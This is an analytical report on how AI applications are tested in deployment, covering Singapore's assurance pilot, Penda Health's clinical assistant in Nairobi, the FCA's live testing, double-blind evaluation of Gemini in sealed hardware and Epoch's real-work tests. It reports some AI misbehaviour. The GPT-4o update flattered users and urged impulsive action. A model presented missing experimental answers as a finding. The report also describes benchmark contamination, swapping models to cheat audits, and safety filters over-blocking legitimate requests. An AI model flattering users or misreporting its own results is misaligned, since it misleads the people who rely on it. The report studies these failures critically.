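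Rewording a question is a fair test of consistency only if the correct answer stays the same. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, about a research assistant for Singapore's lawyers, found that slightly reframing a legal question can change the correct answer. Newer court decisions can also overturn older ones. A tester without legal training might therefore mark a correct answer as inconsistent, or accept one that a newer ruling has made wrong.

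### Grading answers in free text

A script can compare a sepsis model's numeric output with what happened to the patient, but an application that writes a paragraph is harder to grade because many different paragraphs can be right. The pilot's testers relied mainly on human reviewers and on other language models as judges, using each method for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications (the main report's table and text differ by one). About half the tests also used fixed rules, like those in SoftServe's scripts.

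Even a standard measure can have more than one meaning. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source supports every statement in an answer, or only that it contradicts none of them. If the source says only that a shop opens at nine, and a chatbot adds that the shop sells umbrellas, the answer fails under the first definition but passes under the second. A score for a summary can also give every fact equal weight, although a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps may be useless however good the rest is.

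Automated judges make mistakes, and these can outnumber the errors they are meant to measure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and two judges each catch 18 of them.

| | Stricter judge | More lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Good answers flagged by mistake | 49 (5% of 980) | 10 (1% of 980) |
| Reported error rate | 6.7% | 2.8% |

Two deployers with equally good applications could thus report very different error rates because they used different judges. A deployer that knows how often its judge is wrong can correct for this:

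true error rate = (reported rate − share of good answers flagged) ÷ (share of wrong answers flagged − share of good answers flagged)

For the stricter judge, the error rate works out to (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 2%. But the deployer has to estimate how often the judge makes mistakes from answers that people have graded. If the judge flags 5 of 100 good answers, its true rate of false flags could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which is too wide a range to measure an error rate of 2%.

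The AI Verify Foundation concludes that human graders alone cannot keep up with the number of answers, so model judges are often necessary. It recommends writing the judge's instructions carefully, comparing its grades extensively with human grades and continuing to monitor it. At the airport, aligning the judges with the agreed criteria took three or four rounds of changes. The foundation also expects testers to replace some model judges with scripts or smaller models, which are cheaper and easier to inspect.

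The organisers also insisted that human experts remain essential at every stage, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results. One organiser told EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, that the technology is "not good enough for us to blindly trust". In four of the 17 tests, it was difficult to get enough of the experts' time.

### Shared methods and private scores

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation "sought no access to the actual results" of the pilot's tests. They published how each pair chose which risks to test, made its test cases, graded the answers and spent its time. The hospital's scores are confidential to the hospital and SoftServe, and the airport study gives no rate of hallucination or refusal. *CityInsights* reports which faults the tester found, but not how many of the roughly 1,000 test interactions went wrong.

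This secrecy probably made it easier to recruit companies, which had already been somewhat reluctant to join public tests in the Netherlands and the United States. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing how often applications failed, or whether those tested in 2026 were better than those tested in 2025.

Another deployer can reuse the method. IMDA has collected common methods in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines. The kit covers five risks and includes advice on how much testing an application needs and what score is good enough. Testing firms also reuse their tools across customers. Guardrails AI, for example, tested the airport's chatbot in 2025 and a clinical chatbot at Changi General Hospital in the sandbox.

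### Alerts that clinicians left unaddressed in Nairobi

Singapore's tests examined the applications' output. The study of AI Consult at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, described at the start, also measured how staff used the tool. Penda built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and included Kenyan guidelines and the clinics' own procedures in the model's instructions.

The rebuilt version checks the record each time a clinician finishes an important part, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the check found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the visit, and the clinician must acknowledge it but doesn't have to follow it.

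From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Clinicians had the first month to get used to the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than those without it.

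| Type of error | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Ordering tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda found that, at the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts left about as many problems in place as those who could not. Penda also reviewed the alerts and judged them generally good.

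Staff who watched clinicians at work found that one cause was the tool's slowness. So many clinicians were using it at once that its advice often arrived too late, which had not happened in testing before the launch. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine. In the early weeks, red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

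Penda rewrote the software so that it responded in less than three seconds on average. From March it appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

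The study can't separate the effect of the faster software from that of the coaching. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap, so some of the apparent growth in error reductions may be due to chance. But the alert records clearly show that clinicians had started to resolve more of the problems. A test of the advice alone would have missed the trouble, as it would have with the tool's first version.

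The silent group made the problem easy to see. A hospital that shows a tool's advice to half its staff and hides it from the rest can measure both whether the advice is right and whether staff follow it.

### Better records and the same recovery

The physicians graded written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer ones. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better note-keeping rather than better care. The physicians also disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between pairs of physicians was 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

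Korom and colleagues repeated the grading with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other, but their grades showed larger reductions in treatment errors, 22% and 19%, compared with 13% from the physicians' grades. Korom and colleagues suggest caution because the clinicians had been adjusting their records to satisfy one language model, and another language model then graded those records. A site that uses a model to judge a model-based assistant risks overstating the assistant's benefit in the same way.

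Patients did not clearly benefit from the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinician did not, and the gap could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the calls. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

A later randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics measured the tool's effect on patients. It enrolled 9,691, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, so the trial found no benefit in its main outcome. Clinicians with the tool again kept better records and made better treatment plans. The University of Birmingham, which ran the trial, also describes the tool as safe in its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician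 decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Treatment rarely failed in either group, so even a trial of this size could have missed a real effect. If the groups were equal in size and patients' outcomes were independent, the true difference could be anything from about 0.4 percentage points in the tool's favour to 0.8 points against it. Patients were grouped by clinician, which probably widens that range. A tool can also help in cases too rare to affect an average. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted a referral for an infant with a heart defect, whom the clinician would otherwise have sent home.

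Following a model's advice can also do harm. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics in which a language model gave a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians adopted the recommendation at least partly in 59% of those cases, or about one visit in 22 overall. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. Getting clinicians to act on more of the tool's advice helps only if the advice is right often enough, so a clinic has to measure both how often clinicians follow the advice and how often it is right.

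### British firms and their regulator

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, runs a programme called AI Live Testing. According to Retail Banker International, firms in the programme try their AI applications on real customers in a controlled setting. Like the American state sandboxes, the programme can show how people use a product. But the FCA relies on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. Firms at an earlier stage can experiment in a separate programme, the Supercharged Sandbox.

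The first group of firms in the FCA's AI live testing started in late 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing*. A second group of eight began in April 2026. FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* lists all eight, including the payments company GoCardless. Scottish Widows, a pensions company owned by Lloyds, is in both groups. The applications include investment guidance, credit-score information, agents that make payments and systems that look for money laundering.

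The tests concentrate on how firms manage risk and monitor their applications in use, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme*. The FCA has not announced a common score, and one would be hard to design for such different products. Live use does not reveal every error. A bank can check whether its system's money-laundering alerts were justified, but it may never learn about laundering the system missed.

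The FCA's technical partner is Advai, a British company that also tested a fact-checking service in Singapore's pilot. A testing firm can therefore carry methods between the two programmes, even if the deployers never meet.

So far the FCA has published more about the programme than about its results. The FCA's *FS25/5*, a statement on the original proposal, drew on 67 responses from firms, academics and others. The FCA has promised to report on good and poor practice later in 2026. Its evaluation of the tests is due in the first quarter of 2027, after the second group has finished.

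### What another deployer can use

| | Singapore's pilot and sandbox | Penda Health | FCA's AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they test | A different application at each deployer | One application at 15 clinics | A different application at most firms |
| Test cases | Past, simulated and hostile | Real visits | Real customers |
| Results | Mostly private | Published | Evaluation due in early 2027 |
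| What others can reuse | Test methods and the starter kit | The instructions to the model, the study design and the rollout | Planned guidance on good and poor practice |

Penda's study comes closest to a shared testbed, because every clinic ran the same application and used the same measures. But one organisation manages all the clinics, and they share a record system. Another health service could copy Penda's instructions to the model, replace the Kenyan guidelines with its own and repeat the study. It should not expect the same reduction in errors, because the reduction also depended on coaching and on the clinicians' existing habits.

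In the other two programmes, a deployer can learn how to run a test but not how its application compares with anyone else's. This is partly unavoidable, because an airport chatbot and a colonoscopy summariser do different tasks. But five of the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot were products for business customers, so many organisations may use each one. Customers of the same product could run a common set of tests on their own documents and compare the results. The pilot paired each product with testers for a single exercise, so it could not show how much performance varied between customers.

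Hospitals could also share some of the work. A script that applies the colonoscopy guideline is equally valid at any hospital that follows it. A hospital reusing the script would still have to supply its own reports, with their own abbreviations, and ask an expert for the right answers.

### Faults that a developer could have found

In few of these cases, a local test contradicted a good central score. The models had general benchmark results, but nobody had published a score for answering questions about City Developments' leases or summarising Changi General Hospital's reports. Penda is the clearest exception. Its reviewers had judged the advice good, but clinicians then left so many alerts unresolved that diagnosis and treatment barely improved in the first month.

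Whether an earlier test could have found a fault depends on who ran it. Before the launch of a property company's chatbot, an outside tester using a single company's data discovered that the chatbot failed to find figures in the company's database. The chatbot's builder could also have discovered this, but OpenAI could not have. Penda could have found the slow responses by simulating a hundred clinicians working at once, but someone had to watch clinicians work to discover that they wrote their notes too late to use the advice.

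These tests also led to more changes than most of the medical comparisons did. City Developments fixed its chatbot and had it retested, and Penda changed its software and its staff training. Both organisations controlled the application they were testing, so they could act on a bad result without waiting for the model's developer.

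## Testing a closed frontier model on private questions

Penda Health's assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the records it checked went to computers that Penda did not control. Anyone who tests a closed model has the same problem, because the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers set during training) on its own machines and the tester has to send its questions there. In the brain tumour competition, the models went to the hospitals instead, but developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) guard their weights closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of such weights in order to keep its questions secret.

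Their report describes a test that ran the model on the questions inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed hardware that MedPerf now also uses. Neither owner could see what the other had put in.

### What each side risks

A developer that hands over a model's weights cannot take them back. The recipient, or a thief, could run the model without paying or remove its safeguards.

An evaluator that hands over its questions risks contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. The model may then do well on those questions without improving on others like them. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of hostile prompts, and a test contains 1,000 such prompts. If half of them have leaked and the model has learned safe answers to those, it gives 50 harmful answers instead of 100. The measured rate drops to 5%, but the model still gives harmful answers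 to 10% of new hostile prompts.

Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who in 2024 found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of the 31 models they examined. In 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models, so the problem may be worst for frontier models.

Evaluators usually rely on contracts and on developers' promises not to store prompts. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) also lists testing at the developer's premises under strict rules. These measures may work well, but an outsider can rarely check them. The security company Dragos recently found a way to check, by sending about two million prompts containing fake passwords to AI services and watching for anyone who tried to use the passwords. At least three companies that run models for others showed signs of a leak, according to *Data processing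 incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many such companies, removed three of them and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 of the model services it lists. The case shows that a published privacy policy is weak protection for a secret test, though it is not evidence about how Google or OpenAI handle prompts.

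Some deployers need only a contract. A bank that already sends customers' documents to a model every day exposes little more by sending similar documents as a test. Secrecy matters more to a hospital that hasn't decided whether to trust the developer with its records, and to an evaluator that wants to reuse its questions on next year's models. It also matters when the questions themselves are dangerous, as some questions about biological weapons are.

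### Remote attestation

Sealed hardware encrypts its memory, which keeps out the machine's operator. The tester still has to know which program will read its questions once they are inside. Remote attestation is the procedure that establishes this from a distance:

1. The chip's maker builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing. The maker publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
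2. As the sealed environment starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The chip signs a report of these hashes, together with a random number that the tester has just supplied. The random number proves that the report is fresh.
4. The tester compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to. If the software is open source and always compiles to an identical file, the tester can compute the expected hashes itself.
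5. The report also contains a public key that the environment created when it started. If everything matches, the tester uses that key to set up an encrypted connection that only this environment can read, and sends its data.

Attestation covers only what the hardware has measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), which covers a service on similar hardware, advises developers never to trust unmeasured data. Even if a program's hash matches, the program may be unsafe, so somebody still has to read the code.

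When the code is also a trade secret, Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code, while a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection. A reader could then be fairly sure that the hidden code sends nothing out, without learning how the model works.

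### From GPT-2 to Gemini

PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinates all this. It lets organisations propose, approve and run a computation on data they do not show each other. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent most of the rest writing and approving the computation.

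The pilot that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 used a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and unpublished prompts, whereas nothing in the rehearsal was really secret. The two evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

| | 2024 rehearsal | AVERI's test | Singapore's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, closed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, closed |
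| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Reserve prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark | The institute's own prompts, meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Google | Google |

No model had ever processed the AILuminate prompts. They covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

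1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and any code for grading.
2. One party starts the sealed environment and pays for it. That party can switch the environment off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests an attestation report and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, the parties first exchange mock versions of the model and prompts to develop their code on.
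5. Each party uploads its code and its secret files over an encrypted connection.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, with any blacked-out parts, and approves it. Nothing runs until both have done so.
7. The environment runs the model on the prompts and sends the results only to the parties named in the agreement. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The results of AVERI's test included the model's answers, which AVERI decrypted and its staff graded. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

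The technical report gives no price for the pilot. It puts the slowdown from the sealed hardware at under 5%, but this figure comes from the chip maker, NVIDIA, and was not measured in the pilot. Hardware of this kind has improved quickly. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a similar system at Cambridge on sealed machines without a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. They also had to compress the model to fit, which was one reason its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 51%.

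With GPUs that can encrypt their own memory, computing is no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort, as the 2024 call had suggested.

### What the pilot established

A large developer was willing to load proprietary weights into a sealed machine alongside prompts the developer could not read, and the test ran to completion. This is real progress over the earlier test, which used GPT-2 and five rows of public data.

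However, the pilot does not show how safe the model is, because the partners published no scores and did not say how many prompts they used. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators give enough information for others to understand and trust a result. The technical report does this for the method but not for Gemini's results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the hidden prompts revealed a weakness that Google's own tests had missed, which anyone running a shared testbed would need to know. The partners could find out by running the hidden prompts and equally difficult public ones on the same model. A much worse result on the hidden prompts would suggest contamination.

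The partners call the model "frontier-class", which overstates how advanced it was. Google had released a preview of it in June 2025, 14 months before the announcement, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*. The model ran on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues accept that the largest models will need clusters of sealed machines. The 2024 team had already pointed out that clusters add a risk, because the timing of messages between the GPUs could reveal how the developer had designed the model.

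The test also used fixed prompts on a bare model, without any company's documents, filters, tools or staff. The organisations in Singapore's earlier pilot found many of their faults in those parts of their deployments.

### Whom the evaluators still had to trust

A sealed environment is private only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together to break into it. The cloud company is often a third party with little interest in the data, but in the pilot it was Google, the company the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its hash, because each build requires a private signing key. Trask and colleagues acknowledge both points.

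Using another company's cloud, as in 2024, would make the evaluators less dependent on Google. But Google would then have to put Gemini's weights on a competitor's machines and trust the same hardware to protect them. If Google won't accept that, evaluators have some reason to wonder how good the protection is.

I think the larger gap is in the software.

 

AVERI could not inspect all of Gemini's code, because rewriting it to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work. The checking tool could not verify the hidden parts, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google states that it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is probably true, and nothing suggests that Google copied any prompts. But attestation could not prove it, because attestation only showed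 that a particular program was running, and AVERI had not been able to read the whole program.

The evaluators also needed to know that the weights in the machine were those of the model Google sells. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, mention swapping in a different model as one way to cheat an audit. The Cambridge prototype guards against this by publishing a hash of the tested model with its score, so customers can later check that the same model is answering them. Trask and colleagues do not describe a check like this for Gemini.

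The chip maker's lowest layers of software are closed, so outsiders cannot check them. Researchers have broken into sealed hardware before, for example by inferring secrets from the timing of its operations. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' chips, which would make a false result harder to produce. But this would also make theft easier, because a thief would only have to break into one maker's chip.

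Recent failures have had simpler causes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes breaches at two companies that run models for customers on sealed hardware. One had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, an attacker exploited a flaw in the software inside the sealed environment. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software involved. Those services were always online, and an environment that runs one approved test and then shuts down gives an attacker far less opportunity.

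### What a score can give away

Even a perfectly sealed test has to release a result, and a result from a small sample can reveal private information about the people in it. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 20 patients and reports only the number of correct diagnoses. A dishonest developer submits a model that always answers "no disease" and learns that it got 15 right, so five patients have the disease. The developer then submits a version that answers "disease" only for women over 90, and the sample includes one. The count will rise to 16 if she has the disease and fall to 14 if she doesn't.

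The hospital can refuse to report on small groups, limit the number of runs, and add random noise to the count. Differential privacy is a formal version of adding noise. It guarantees that changing one patient's record cannot change the probability of any published result by more than a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, a factor of about 2.7, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients. This typically changes the reported accuracy by about 7 percentage points in a sample of 20, which could hide a serious failure, but by only 0.07 points in a sample of 2,000. Small hospitals would therefore lose the most precision. Every further run either weakens the guarantee or requires more noise.

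Repeated scoring also makes test results less reliable, even when the questions stay hidden. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that one developer privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best. Suppose 27 versions each have a true accuracy of 60% and take a 500-question test. Chance moves each score by about 2.2 points, and if those errors are independent, the highest score will typically be about 64%. The evaluator therefore has to record every run and publish the number of runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *11 Design* covers a further safeguard, the Ladder algorithm, which releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

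### Failures that only one side can examine

AVERI could read every prompt and answer and so could study the model's mistakes, but Google could not. If an evaluator reports that a model failed on 8% of prompts about self-harm, the developer knows roughly where to look but has no example to reproduce and no way to dispute the grading. A second grader, bound by the same secrecy, could check a sample of the grades. The evaluator could also give the developer some of the failed prompts and stop using them, but giving up 20 of 1,000 prompts after every test would use up a tenth of them in five tests.

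A hospital that tested a closed model on its own records would be in the same position as AVERI if it received the individual answers. Its doctors could check the record behind an answer marked wrong and see whether the error was in the answer or the label, which the organisers of the brain tumour competition often could not do. But under the general design in the technical report, the evaluator receives only summary figures, so the hospital would know the model's error rate but not which patients it got wrong. Before the test, the parties therefore need to agree on what information can leave the machine, considering the need to investigate errors as well as privacy.

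Neither arrangement lets the evaluator look inside the model. An evaluator could ask to run code that examines the model's internal activity, but the developer would have to approve the code.

### From two evaluators to many deployers

If 30 deployers each needed a 28-minute call like the one in 2024, the calls would take a manageable 14 hours, but 30 separate legal agreements and code reviews would take far longer. A shared testbed could reduce that work by using one standard contract and one code package, which an independent reviewer reads once. Each deployer would then only have to check that the hash in the attestation report matched the reviewed package. Participants in 2024 wanted something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

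Testing whole applications would be harder. A chatbot that searches a company's database needs a copy of the database inside the sealed environment, because every connection to the outside is a possible leak. Staff cannot work inside the environment, so to study how they use a model, the organisers would have to keep the environment running for weeks and let them connect to it. It would then resemble the permanent services that attackers breached in November.

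The deployers might also want to keep their scores from one another. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes ways to combine many parties' figures so that only the total is visible. This protects the participants but can hide the local failures the testbed is meant to find. If a model has an error rate of 2% at 29 equally large deployers and 30% at the last, the average is 2.9%. The last deployer could see that its own rate was far above the average, but nobody else would know about the failure. Publishing the spread as well as the average, or the number of sites above an agreed limit, would help reveal such cases.

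Better technology also doesn't oblige a developer to take part. Beers and Toner note that in every use of PySyft up to then, the model's owner could refuse any question. They propose laws that would require companies to cooperate with important research. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an early funder of PySyft, but here they are describing a limit of the software.

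The next step may come from NIST, the American standards agency, which plans to use PySyft for evaluations on sensitive real-world data. Such data would be closer than the Gemini pilot's prompts to what a hospital or bank needs to test.

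## What users' own tests could add to frontier model evaluation

The prompts in the Gemini test were secret, but evaluators had written them, so they were not work that an organisation needed done. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks that its own staff do and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In the November round, none of the six models met that standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

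Two of the six, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On Epoch's own hand-graded tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. A company choosing by the index would have had no reason to prefer either model.

### Tasks from one office

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round, held in October. Each model received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research projects. It had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

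*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores AI models' work by the share of requirements it meets on a rubric, using the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. The October leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, which the paper counts as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the same work from a person. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the missing answers as a finding about those models.

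OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the same model, reports scores of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Those scores and the 65% are on different scales, so the difference between them means little. Comparing the models' rankings is fairer. In November, the two leaders were level on the index but well apart on Epoch's tasks.

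Some of that gap may be due to chance. Suppose the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% confidence interval for a 17-point gap would run from about zero to 34 points. A second attempt at each task would help show how much of the gap was due to luck.

Part of the gap may also arise because two models can reach the same index total with different strengths. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives separate scores for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A deployer that mostly writes software would learn more from the software engineering score, which is available without a local test.

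Epoch changed how it works because of its tests. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the evaluation and now partly automates chart-making.

### What the next organisation can infer

Another test of professional work ranks the two models in the opposite order. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, built the GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks that it made with 14 specialist partners. The tasks cover fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2.

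That difference is about six tasks out of 206, so it could easily be chance. Both models also lose points because safety classifiers, which are filters, sometimes block requests in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. Still, the GDPx results don't show the large lead that Fable 5.2 had at Epoch. Both results can be right, since a research group that needs clear charts and a company that designs chips want different things from a model.

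A single organisation's result cannot be used to predict the next organisation's score, because it does not show how much results vary between organisations. Even with results from the four health systems that tested Epic's sepsis model, the predicted range for a fifth was very wide. The faults found in a test may apply elsewhere more reliably than the score. Epoch's example gives any laboratory that lets a model run experiments a reason to check whether the model mistakes its own set-up errors for discoveries.

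### An update that trial users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this behaviour got past the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

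Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' concerns and decided to launch the update.

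The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A panel of deployers could have helped only by testing the update before launch, since one that started afterwards would hardly have been quicker. Its usefulness would then have depended on what it measured. Measuring user satisfaction would have repeated OpenAI's mistake. The brain tumour competition had a similar weakness, because annotators who made the same errors as the models gave those errors good scores.

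The choice of panel members would also have mattered. OpenAI admits that it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A panel of banks, airports and software companies would have seen few such conversations, but a counselling charity might have noticed the problem quickly.

A central test could also have caught the sycophancy. A tester can ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, and count how often the model gives way. OpenAI's specification for the model's behaviour already had a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, points out in Fortune (2025). OpenAI has since begun adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some updates early.

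The best argument for a panel is what happened with the expert testers. They warned OpenAI before launch, but OpenAI had no rule that gave their warning enough weight. Twenty outside organisations with the same complaint would have been harder to overrule than a few employees, especially if OpenAI had agreed in advance how many complaints would delay a launch.

Deployers can also judge how much encouragement is appropriate in their own work. OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledges that one default personality cannot suit all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Praise that keeps a language student practising could do harm in a debt advice application.

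### Right once, or right every time

Deployers often need a model to answer correctly every time, which ordinary benchmarks rarely measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this consistency centrally at Google, using questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam's 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

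The researchers asked every question six times. They then calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right:

| Right answers out of six | Chance that one answer is right | Chance that four answers are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% |

To get a score for a family, they multiplied the chances for its four questions. A model therefore does well only if it is right 16 times out of 16. These are the results for five of the 18 models:

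| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models on the stricter measure averaged 85.8%. Fable 5.2, which beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch's tasks, trails it here by almost 19. Much of this reversal is due to images, since mistakes in visual perception made up about 73% of wrong answers across all models. A law firm that works only with text could reasonably give this ranking less weight than a warehouse that photographs its stock.

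Gemini 4 Carbon's mistakes must cluster on certain questions. If it had an independent 95.6% chance of being right each time, it would get all 16 right only about 49% of the time, compared with the measured 80.5%. Yet a model that fails one question is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in the same family, so a deployer that tests one wording learns little about how the model will handle another. The deployer would do better to test the requests it expects most often, in the words its staff use, and run each one several times.

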